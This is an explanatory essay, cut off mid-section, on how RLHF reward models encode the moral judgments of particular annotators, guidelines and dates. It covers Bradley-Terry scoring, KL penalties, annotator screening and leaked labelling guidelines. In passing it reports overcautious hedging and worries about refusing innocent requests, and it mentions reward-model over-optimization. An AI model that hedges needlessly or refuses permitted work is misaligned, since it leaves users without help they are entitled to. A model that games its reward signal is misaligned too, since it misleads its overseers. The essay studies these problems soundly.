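# How RLHF reward models fix the moral judgments of one group of annotators at one time

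## How human comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people tend to choose over other answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good. For example, no program can check whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, but most people who read two such letters can tell which one they would rather receive. Developers collect many choices of this kind and fit a second model, called the reward model, to them. The reward model outputs a single number for any prompt and answer, and developers use these numbers to train the language model.

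Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and it became widely known with ChatGPT in late 2022. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on a large body of text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into three parts. Developers train the model on sample answers, tune it on preferences (the part that includes RLHF), and train it on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Because moral questions have no answer key, human choices matter most for them during preference tuning.

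### One comparison

In an invented example, a user writes that her brother borrowed 800 dollars in the spring and has stopped replying, and she asks for a text message to send him. The language model produces two. In message A, she gives him until Friday and mentions their parents. In message B, she asks whether he is all right and offers to take the money in instalments. An annotator, someone the developer pays to compare answers, reads both and picks B.

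That pick is a preference label. In the standard setup, only this label passes to the next step, without the annotator's reasons or any judgment that B is a good message. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of the answers may be wrong.

Real projects often collect several comparisons from each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose method later ones built on. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced far more comparisons.

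The reward model starts as a copy of a language model. Engineers take off the final layer, which would predict the next word, and attach a small one that outputs a score, r. At first the score is meaningless. It gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person chooses one answer over the other:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

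Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, two points to 88 percent, and three points to 95 percent. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring response is preferred, which is how *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains its reward model's scores.

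Say that partway through training the two messages score r(A) = 0.4 and r(B) = 1.4. The formula then gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of 73 percent. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss for this pair is 0.31. Had she picked A, it would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs, which for this pair means pushing B's score up and A's down. The size of the push is one minus the predicted probability of her choice, so it is 0.27 here and would have been 0.73 had she picked A. A surprising label therefore changes the scores more than one that agrees with the rest of the data. When annotators disagree over similar pairs, their labels push the scores in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel out at a smaller gap in score.

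The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero and no level at which an answer becomes acceptable. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores until the annotators' own sample answers averaged zero.

The formula also has no term for who made the choice, or when. It assumes that all the choices reflect a single score, which the annotators report with some noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that pooling comparisons from many people produces a single score that depends on the sampling and the loss function, not a neutral human preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the labels are judgments people make under instructions, in a cultural setting and often in a hurry. The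 mathematics can be sound and the fit excellent, but the score still reflects the judgments of those annotators at that time.

### Training against the finished scorer

Once the reward model is trained, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators take no part in this stage. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's team used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. If one of those prompts had come from a landlord who wanted a message to a tenant behind on rent, a reward model fitted to other cases, like that of the brother and the 800 dollars, would have scored the answer.

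Left to itself, this procedure goes wrong. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases it hard enough ends up with answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model:

R = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the model before this training began. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues use this penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those used to fit the reward model.

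β has a further effect that bears on whose judgment survives. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues write out the exact solution of this problem: the new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Suppose messages A and B start out equally likely and 73 percent of annotators would choose B, a gap of one point. With β at 1, the finished model gives B 73 percent of the time that it gives either, matching the annotators. With β at 0.5, the figure is 88 percent. InstructGPT used 0.02, and at that value the exact solution gives B practically always. A finite training run need not get that far, but the direction is clear enough. At low β, a view that a quarter of the annotators held can all but vanish from the answers.

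Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues built on this solution, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. It still needs a fixed set of comparisons that particular people made earlier, and its inventors expected users to reuse public datasets instead of collecting new ones.

### Where moral judgment comes in

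Very little of this material consists of moral questions. Among the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 1.1 percent were tagged as requesting a moral judgment, 6.9 percent as containing sensitive content and 7.7 percent as requesting opinionated content. If the 1.1 percent held for all 33,207 prompts, about 365 would request a moral judgment. These figures are rough because the team changed its tags during the project, so not every prompt had a value for every field. In the validation set, the share for moral judgment was only 0.3 percent. The figures also describe only one system, from 2022. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex later models have not released full details of their training, which is one reason to rely on older figures.

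An audit of a different dataset had similar results. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) hand-coded 6,501 items from HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, by the human value each item expressed. Information seeking came first with 37 percent, followed by wisdom and knowledge with 31 percent. Justice and human and animal rights, counted together, came last with 3 percent. But each item got only one label. A request for a recipe counts as information seeking even if one of the two answers lectures the user about eating meat, which makes the annotator's choice between them in some sense a moral one.

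Moral judgments usually enter the comparisons through requests that don't ask for them. The woman with the 800 dollars asked for a text message, not for an opinion on what siblings owe each other. Still, an annotator who prefers B to A expresses a view about debts within a family, patience, and bringing in the parents, and the reward model will score gentler messages somewhat higher in similar cases. An annotator who prefers a refusal to a helpful answer is likewise judging the request. Comparisons between pieces of advice also carry moral judgments. The InstructGPT team did not tag advice in its training prompts, but advice made up 3.9 percent of its test prompts. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style. That is a fair description of the technique, but the moral content is not slight, because choosing whether to sound warm or stern toward someone who has behaved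 badly is a moral decision as well as a stylistic one.

There is some measurement of this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, used a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed what the user had claimed. They then took the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was the more endorsing one and subtracted the share in which it was the less endorsing one. For moral and interpersonal claims that the grader had marked as invalid, where a good answer would presumably push back, the results were:

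| Dataset | Who chose | Margin toward endorsing the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public voting on an open website | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crdworkers playing the part of the user | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | −2.3 points |

A reward model fitted to the first set would tend to give higher scores to answers that side with users who are in the wrong, and one fitted to the third would slightly favor answers that don't. The comparison does not isolate the effect of who the annotators were, since the three sets also differ in their prompts and in the answers offered. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude only that a measured preference depends on who answers, what they see and what they are asked to do.

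### The dates a reward model carries

A reward model has at least three dates besides its release date: those of its pretraining text, its guidelines, and its labels. The underlying language model got its associations from the pretraining text before any annotator was involved. The guidelines are the annotators' written instructions on what to reward.

For InstructGPT, the dates of the base model, the labels and the guidelines are fairly easy to distinguish. The reward model began as a version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in 2020. Four in five of its training prompts came from customers trying out an early InstructGPT model. OpenAI first offered such a model in early 2021, so the labels on those prompts are no older than that. The guidelines have no single date because Ouyang and colleagues kept amending them during the project. Labels from before and after an amendment can be in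 the same dataset, and the loss function does not distinguish between them.

A reward model's labels can also be much newer or older than the text its base model was trained on. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a newer set of human comparisons from the chipmaker Nvidia, along with reward models built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an existing model from Meta. Those labels are newer than the text Llama learned from. Developers also reuse old labels on new models. Anthropic published HH-RLHF in 2022, and in their later audit Obi and colleagues counted at least 109,200 downloads and more than 156 models trained or fine-tuned on it. Developers who collect labels in rounds may also keep the earlier ones, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they retrained on everything gathered so far.

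Fixing annotators' judgments in a reward model matters mainly because those judgments change. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the assumption that preferences stay fixed to control engineering, where the reward function stays the same because the goal does, whereas human preferences drift all the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that a dataset often records only one session with each person, so it cannot show whether the same person would give the same answers a month later.

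Suppose a new group of annotators compares the two messages to the brother in 2031 and mostly picks A. A lasting shift in what people judge right or wrong is moral change, whether or not it is an improvement. It is moral progress only if it is also an improvement by some standard, which anyone calling it progress has to state. The shift is fashion if people changed what they say out of conformity or passing attention, without a new reason. In all three cases, the labels would contain the same prompt, the same two messages, and a mark beside A.

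## Who the annotators are and how they are chosen

Public information about annotators comes from developers' accounts of how they hired them and from short, voluntary surveys. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published some of this information between 2020 and 2022. Academic teams have since recruited their own annotators, partly to find out whether it matters who the annotators are.

### OpenAI's contractors

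OpenAI recruited its roughly 40 InstructGPT annotators through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, which supplies workers to label data. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed them anonymously, and 19 replied. The published nationality percentages fit 18 people: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree.

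The paper describes the annotators as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The survey results match that description only loosely. They have no ethnic category for South Asians, including Bangladeshis, which may be why 53 percent of respondents are listed as Southeast Asian. About half of the annotators did not answer the survey.

OpenAI's earlier summarization project hired annotators through Upwork, Scale and a third supplier, Lionbridge. Of the 21 who answered the project's survey, 45 percent were American and 30 percent Filipino. OpenAI's later pool, hired through overlapping suppliers, was only about one-sixth American. The supply of workers seems a more likely cause of the change than any decision about whose values to use.

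### Screening for agreement

For InstructGPT, OpenAI wanted annotators who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. For legal reasons the team could not hire by demographic criteria, so it assessed applicants on four things:

- how often they flagged the same text as sensitive as the researchers did, where "sensitive" covered anything that could stir strong negative feelings, including political and judgmental text
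- how often they ranked answers the way the researchers did
- how well they answered sensitive prompts themselves, on a scale of 1 to 7, with the researchers as graders
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The team used soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on flagging and ranking and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers, then made the final selection by judgment.

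Every item on this list except the last depends on the researchers' own opinions. This hardly matters for most prompts, since people of any outlook can see when a summary leaves out the main point. But whether a remark about immigrants is offensive is partly a moral question, and an applicant who disagrees with the researchers about it loses marks just as an inattentive applicant would.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the test has 100 items, and the answers to 40 of them depend on moral outlook. Applicants who share the researchers' outlook match their answers on 80 percent of all items. Applicants with a different outlook do just as well on the other 60 items but match on only half of the 40, so their expected score is 68. If passing requires a score of at least 75, about 91 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second will pass. If half of the applicants come from each group,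 about 93 percent of the annotators who start labeling will share the researchers' outlook.

The real test was less mechanical than this, and there is little direct evidence that it narrowed InstructGPT's pool of annotators. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test, and kept their labels out of the training data. The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time (plus or minus 1.5), and the unscreened ones 77.3 percent (plus or minus 1.3). If screening had made people more alike, the screened group should have agreed more often, so this result counts against a large effect on labels in general. But overall agreement is a poor measure of the range of moral views, because only about 1 percent of the training prompts asked for a moral judgment. Two groups could differ sharply on those prompts with hardly any change in the overall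 figure.

Ouyang and colleagues also divided the training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the annotators they were trained on. A reward model trained on some members of the pool therefore predicts the choices of the others fairly well. But all of these annotators had come through the same hiring process, so the experiment cannot show how well the model would predict the choices of people who failed the screening test or never applied.

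The summarization team relied on agreement even more openly. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good by their own judgment, and hired annotators because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. New annotators worked through a paid training set, and for some items they learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with it often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. On one set of comparisons, annotators matched the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers matched each other 73 percent of the time. (Picking at random would give 50 percent.)

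Choosing annotators who agree with the researchers is a reasonable way to get faithful summaries of Reddit posts. It is harder to defend for moral questions, where the researchers have no special claim to be right. It is also unclear whether stricter selection helps the reward model, because accuracy did not improve when the team left out the labels of workers with poorer agreement.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

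*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, describes a pool made up mainly of US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with others from Upwork. Anthropic reviewed the roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers who had produced about 80 percent of the data up to then and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, guessing that good writers would also judge well. It did not screen workers for agreement, and later found that its researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons.

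The lower figure may partly reflect the task, since open conversation leaves more room for taste than summarizing does. It may also mean that the labels kept more of the crowdworkers' own judgment. Choosing people for their writing presumably favors educated native speakers. The team tried workers from other countries and thought their data considerably worse, but based this on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

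The surveys from OpenAI and Anthropic compare as follows:

| Pool | Respondents | Where from | White | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 21 | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 43% | 85% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 32% | 89% |
| Anthropic, regular "select" workers | 28 | Mechanical Turk (US) and Upwork | 68% | 71% |
| Anthropic, general workers | 115 | Mechanical Turk (US) | 82% | 64% |

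Annotators differ most consistently from the general population in education. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from a related Anthropic project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad answers, reports that 66 percent of its workers had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9 percent of the US population in census data. Older people are also scarce. None of Anthropic's 28 select workers was over 54.

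Such surveys count each person once, but a reward model learns from labels, and some people contribute far more labels than others. In the red-teaming project, about 50 of some 300 workers produced about 80 percent of the attacks. A survey of everyone who took part can look fairly balanced even when the data mostly reflect a few dozen people.

Google's *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on an early chatbot, gives similar information about the 116 people who labeled answers for safety and about its other rater pools. It acknowledges that the crowdworkers may not reflect the chatbot's users and that people aged 25 to 34 are overrepresented.

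### PRISM's international sample

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, aimed to build a broader pool. In November and December 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. They matched one sample to the British census and one to the American census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to keep places with many Prolific workers from making up too much of the sample.

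Participants first filled in a survey about their background and values. They then talked with chatbots, often about controversial subjects of their own choosing, and rated up to four answers at a time on a slider. They had no guidelines on what made an answer good. The sample still skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

The ranking of 21 language models changed with the make-up of the sample. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, one of Meta's Llama models fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement is noise, because rankings from samples of 100 people varied a good deal. Groups also discussed different topics, but people's preferences still differed when they had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists.

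Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group pick one model for everybody. They drew random groups from the US sample, let each group choose the model it rated highest, and checked how the wider population had rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to choose poorly, which is a reason to worry about datasets that depend on 20 prolific workers. Groups of 100 men tended to choose worse for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from the full sample.

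The result for race is less straightforward. Groups of 100 white people chose models that the population as a whole rated higher, on average, than the models mixed groups chose, but nonwhite participants were worse off, which the average alone doesn't show.

### Whether identity changes the label

PRISM compares whole models, so its results give little evidence about which judgments people disagree on. More controlled experiments give everyone the same text. Most use offensive or harmful material, which involves moral judgment more than the typical chatbot request does.

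In an influential early study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. More conservative annotators tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.37, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Specific beliefs predicted these ratings better than politics did, with correlations of −0.51 for a scale of racist beliefs and +0.45 for the belief that hate speech does harm.

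Gender and race had smaller effects. Women rated the anti-Black posts about a third of a standard deviation more offensive than men did. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59, but the two groups did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more toxic than liberals did, so they were not simply harder to offend. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings.

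*DICES Dataset* (2023) applied this approach to chatbots. Many raters judged the safety of each conversation, and the dataset records their votes by demographic group so that others can study the disagreement.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to RLHF practice in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by having 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender on five scales. Men rated answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from a model that estimates odds, so they probably describe how likely each group was to give a higher rating, not differences in average score.

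Of the 20 pairings of a rating scale with gender, age, politics or ethnicity, 13 showed no significant difference. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by politics, ethnicity or age, and ratings of helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness did not differ significantly by gender. People within a group also disagreed with each other a lot, so a developer can infer only a little about an annotator's labels from traits such as gender and politics. Agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

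Differences between annotator groups affect the trained model. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on the ratings of different groups, using equal amounts of data. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's.

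Other recent results are just as mixed. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examines how annotators labeled tweets as sexist or not. It finds no significant effect of gender or age, but ethnicity and region did matter. The odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator, while the odds for a Latino annotator were 0.46 times those for a white annotator. If a white annotator had a 20 percent chance of calling a tweet sexist, these ratios would imply a chance of about 58 percent for a Black annotator and 10 percent for a Latino annotator.

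Annotators from Africa, however, had an odds ratio of 0.06 for calling a tweet sexist. If the effects multiply, as they do in a standard model of this kind, a Black annotator from Africa would have about 0.33 times the odds of a white annotator from the comparison region. Black annotators therefore don't all share one view, and a US-only pool and an international one could give opposite impressions of them. The content of the tweet mattered more than any of these traits.

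Politics also affected some labels more than others in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), where crowdworkers labeled social media posts about US elections. The link between a worker's ideology and the label "speculation" had a strength of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The link between party affiliation and "conspiracy" was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.07, and use of "satire" did not vary by party. Conservatives used "speculation" less often and "hate speech" more often.

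The clearest null result comes from *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), in which 550 raters chose the preferable of two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders chose the action that displayed a given trait at similar rates. But these rates are averages over many scenarios, so two groups could each choose such actions half the time and still disagree about which scenarios call for them. The reported breakdown also leaves out politics and specific beliefs, which had the largest effects in the study by Sap and colleagues.

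Demographic quotas make an annotator pool's moral views more varied on some questions but not on others. A pool could match the census perfectly while everyone in it held similar views about free speech, for example. A developer who wanted a range of moral views would have to ask applicants what they believe and avoid rejecting them for their answers.

### Current disclosure and the use of experts

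Public information about commercial annotator pools has not kept up with the models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) notes that OpenAI discloses few details, and relies on the InstructGPT survey to describe the annotators. It also reports that ChatGPT users in 193 countries could send feedback by January 2024, and counts this as a gain in diversity. The people who can respond are more diverse, but this doesn't show that their feedback affects training, and users who rate answers without pay are self-selected.

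The rater demographics in the 2025 and 2026 papers described above are for participants in research studies, not the annotators used for commercial models. A useful disclosure for a current model would cover at least what OpenAI reported in 2022: the number of annotators, the suppliers, the screening test and a survey. It should also give the share of labels that came from the busiest annotators, since the number of annotators doesn't show how the labels were divided among them.

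Developers now also pay specialists, such as physicians, lawyers and programmers, to judge answers in their own fields. This makes a credential the entry requirement in pools where most people already had degrees, and the specialists bring their profession's moral habits as well as its knowledge. A physician's training is an excellent reason to trust her on the right dose of a painkiller, but a weaker reason to trust her on whether to tell a dying man's family before telling him. A single comparison between two answers can involve both questions.

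It is hard to say how far this shifts the labels. The study of sexist tweets found no significant difference between annotators with bachelor's and master's degrees, so extra schooling may matter little by itself, but the study did not compare professionals with the people they serve.

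## What the annotation guidelines settle in advance

Before annotators compare any answers, they read the developer's guidelines, which define the terms they will judge by, rank those terms for cases where they conflict, and give worked examples. The developer has therefore already decided much of what makes one answer better than another.

### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues published the instructions annotators followed in InstructGPT's final evaluations. Annotators had to check that each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer followed the user's intention in clear language, did not ramble, and did not assume that "the president" meant the US president. A truthful answer contained accurate information and did not mislead the user. If someone asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer corrected the premise instead of calling the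 matter unclear.

Harmlessness has the most moral content of the three. OpenAI's team defined harm to include any physical, psychological or social harm to people, loss of or damage to property, damage to the environment, and harm to institutions or resources that human wellbeing depends on. The team expected harmless answers to treat people with kindness and respect and not to denigrate groups. It also expected them to contain no sexual or violent material unless the user had asked for it, give no bad real-world advice and promote nothing illegal.

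These rules are mostly sensible, but they take moral positions. They accept violent material if the user asks for it, and they treat the law as a moral limit without saying which country's law. The definition covers animals only as part of the environment or as somebody's property. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of mice, and one answer recommends glue traps while the other recommends snap traps because they kill faster. An annotator who cares about the mice could still pick the snap traps, since the instructions also told her to use her best judgment. But the definition gives her no reason to, and that would remain true until someone rewrote it, even if people came to care more about mice.

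When the three criteria conflicted in the evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually took priority over helpfulness. An annotator could rank the more helpful answer first only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was outside "high stakes" areas such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice. If two answers were about equally helpful but harmful or untruthful in different ways, she ranked the one more likely to harm an end user lower. If she couldn't tell which was more likely to do so, she marked a tie. In borderline cases, she considered which answer she would rather get from a customer assistant.

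OpenAI's team put helpfulness first in the training labels. The researchers wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". But to teach a model to refuse requests, they would have had to decide which ones it should refuse in applications with different levels of risk, and the model might have started refusing innocent requests too. They left those decisions to later work. The reward model therefore learned from labels based on a ranking of values that the researchers themselves regarded as provisional.

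The finished model's behavior was largely consistent with this priority ranking. It usually followed the user's instructions even where harm could result, and when told to write something toxic, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues did not test how much of this behavior came from the ranking.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" acknowledges that, besides the annotators' preferences, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, where a single reply could settle every similar case that followed. At first annotators marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced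 it with narrower questions, including whether an answer denigrated "a protected class", a legal category that legislatures and courts revise.

All 19 annotators who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do. Clear instructions help make labels consistent, and the survey result also suggests that the annotators understood OpenAI's choices.

### A loan application under both priorities

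In a hypothetical case, a man applying for a car loan asks for one sentence about his income. He earned $4,000 a month as a warehouse supervisor until the job ended last Friday, and he would rather the lender didn't know. Answer A reads, "For the past year I have earned $4,000 a month as a warehouse supervisor." Answer B adds that the job has just ended and that he is looking for another. Answer A is literally true, but it will lead the lender to the wrong conclusion.

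The annotator thinks people should be open with lenders, but she doesn't think this man is a crook. Under the training priority, she first asks which answer helps the user do what he wants. Answer A does, because B discloses the one thing he hoped to leave out.

Under the evaluation rules, she considers harm first. Answer A could deceive the lender and leave the man with payments he can't afford, so she initially favors B. She then checks whether the exception applies. A is arguably much more helpful, and she might even call it only slightly more harmful. But loan applications are on the list of high-stakes areas, so the exception doesn't apply and she picks B. Her opinion about openness toward lenders hasn't changed.

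The effect on the reward model can be large. Suppose annotators choose the answer their instructions favor 80 percent of the time. The reward model would score A about 1.4 points above B under the training priority, and B above A by the same amount under the evaluation rules. If the instructions stayed fixed, 60 of every 100 annotators would have to change their own views and switch sides to produce the same reversal. If a dataset held equal numbers of labels made under each priority, the two answers would get equal scores, which neither set of instructions supports.

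### What small changes in wording do

A developer can also shift the labels without changing any priority, by asking a different question. In an invented example, an annotator reads a joke about priests. She answers no if asked whether the joke is offensive, because it doesn't offend her. She answers yes if asked whether most people would find it offensive, and no if asked whether it is so offensive that the system should be unable to produce it.

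Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts instructions by whose views should determine the answer. To answer "Which best fits company policy?", annotators must guess what the employer wants, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" requires a guess about other people. Under other wordings, annotators decide for themselves how the system should behave. Coyne cites a large literature in which tiny differences in the wording of questions substantially change people's answers, so most of the evidence is about questions in general. On annotation itself, Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the model.

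"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" describes one suspected case of annotation instructions affecting a model's answers. InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that this came partly from an instruction to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Annotators may have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score those answers higher. No experiment tested this explanation, but it is plausible, and it would work the same way on moral questions. An annotator who rewards humility will tend to prefer "people disagree about this" to a verdict, even when she has a firm view of her own.

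### Anthropic's undefined terms

For the 2022 dataset HH-RLHF, Anthropic's team mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because it wanted to test training techniques, not prescribe definitions. It collected the two kinds of judgment separately. In some conversations, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In others, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, which the team then treated as the worse answer.

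Crowdworkers had no written rule for weighing helpfulness against harm. The trade-off came later, when the researchers trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data together, and it depended partly on how much of each they used.

Leaving terms like "harmful" undefined gives annotators more room to apply their own morals, which may have contributed to the low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. New workers can also interpret such a term differently from workers in 2022 without anyone editing the guidelines, whereas new workers who follow detailed definitions like OpenAI's keep the old meaning.

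### Reported guidelines for later models

Much of the public evidence about the instructions given to contractors for later models comes from leaks. Companies also publish specifications of how their models should behave, but these may not match the contractors' instructions.

OpenAI published some guidelines for ChatGPT in February 2023. On touchy subjects such as racism, the chatbot was to offer other people's viewpoints rather than "judge one group as good or bad" (Kopytoff, 2023, *‘I can’t answer that’*).

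Two years later, xAI treated a similar problem differently in its instructions for its chatbot Grok. In a training document, the company told its annotators, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a reprint of a Business Insider investigation. The document defined wokeness as attention to important social facts and issues, especially racial and social justice, and then called it "a breeding ground for bias". CBS News adds that, under xAI's onboarding documents, Grok was not to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, but was also not to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not.

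One of xAI's sample prompts was whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Suppose one answer explains the competing definitions of racism and who holds them, and another gives a verdict. An annotator following OpenAI's 2023 wording would favor the first. A tutor following xAI's wording has to decide first whether both sides have merit, and she decides this after reading a warning about wokeness. Neither instruction is neutral, since even presenting a question as open takes a position on it. Presenting the morality of slavery as an open question, for example, would imply that there is reasonable doubt about whether it was wrong.

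Surge AI, which hires contractors to train other companies' models, had safety guidelines last updated in July 2024. Futurism describes them, citing a report in *Inc.* The guidelines covered topics including medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence, and paired requests a chatbot should refuse with requests it could answer. A chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people all wanting to push a "gay agenda", but could tell a joke about gay people that was neither insulting nor likely to put them at risk. It should refuse to explain how to break into an office building, but could describe in general terms how intruders avoid security and look for unsecured entrances.

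The guidelines also included a rule that answers should not encourage anything illegal, which makes the right label depend on place and date. For example, growing cannabis at home is legal in Colorado but a crime in Texas. Surge told *Inc.* that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, so it is weak evidence about any particular model, but better evidence of how detailed the moral distinctions in such documents can be.

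The company that sells the model may not have written, or even seen, all of the instructions. The Tom's Guide article *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a list of sources that Surge used in fine-tuning work for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said it did not know about the list, which Surge had reportedly drawn up on its own.

Google reportedly changed its rules on who should judge a question. Raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had been free to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, as OpenAI's annotators generally did. Android Authority reports that new rules told them not to skip prompts that needed specialized knowledge. Google replied, in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), that raters should rate the parts they understood, and that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms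 but helped it measure how well its systems worked. On a question about withdrawing a dying patient's feeding tube, a rater without medical training might understand little except the tone, and her rating would then favor whichever answer sounded kinder. Under the old rule, she could have skipped the question.

### Meta's revision of August 2025

Meta's guidelines show the clearest dated change in moral content. A Reuters investigation, which appears in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, describes an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

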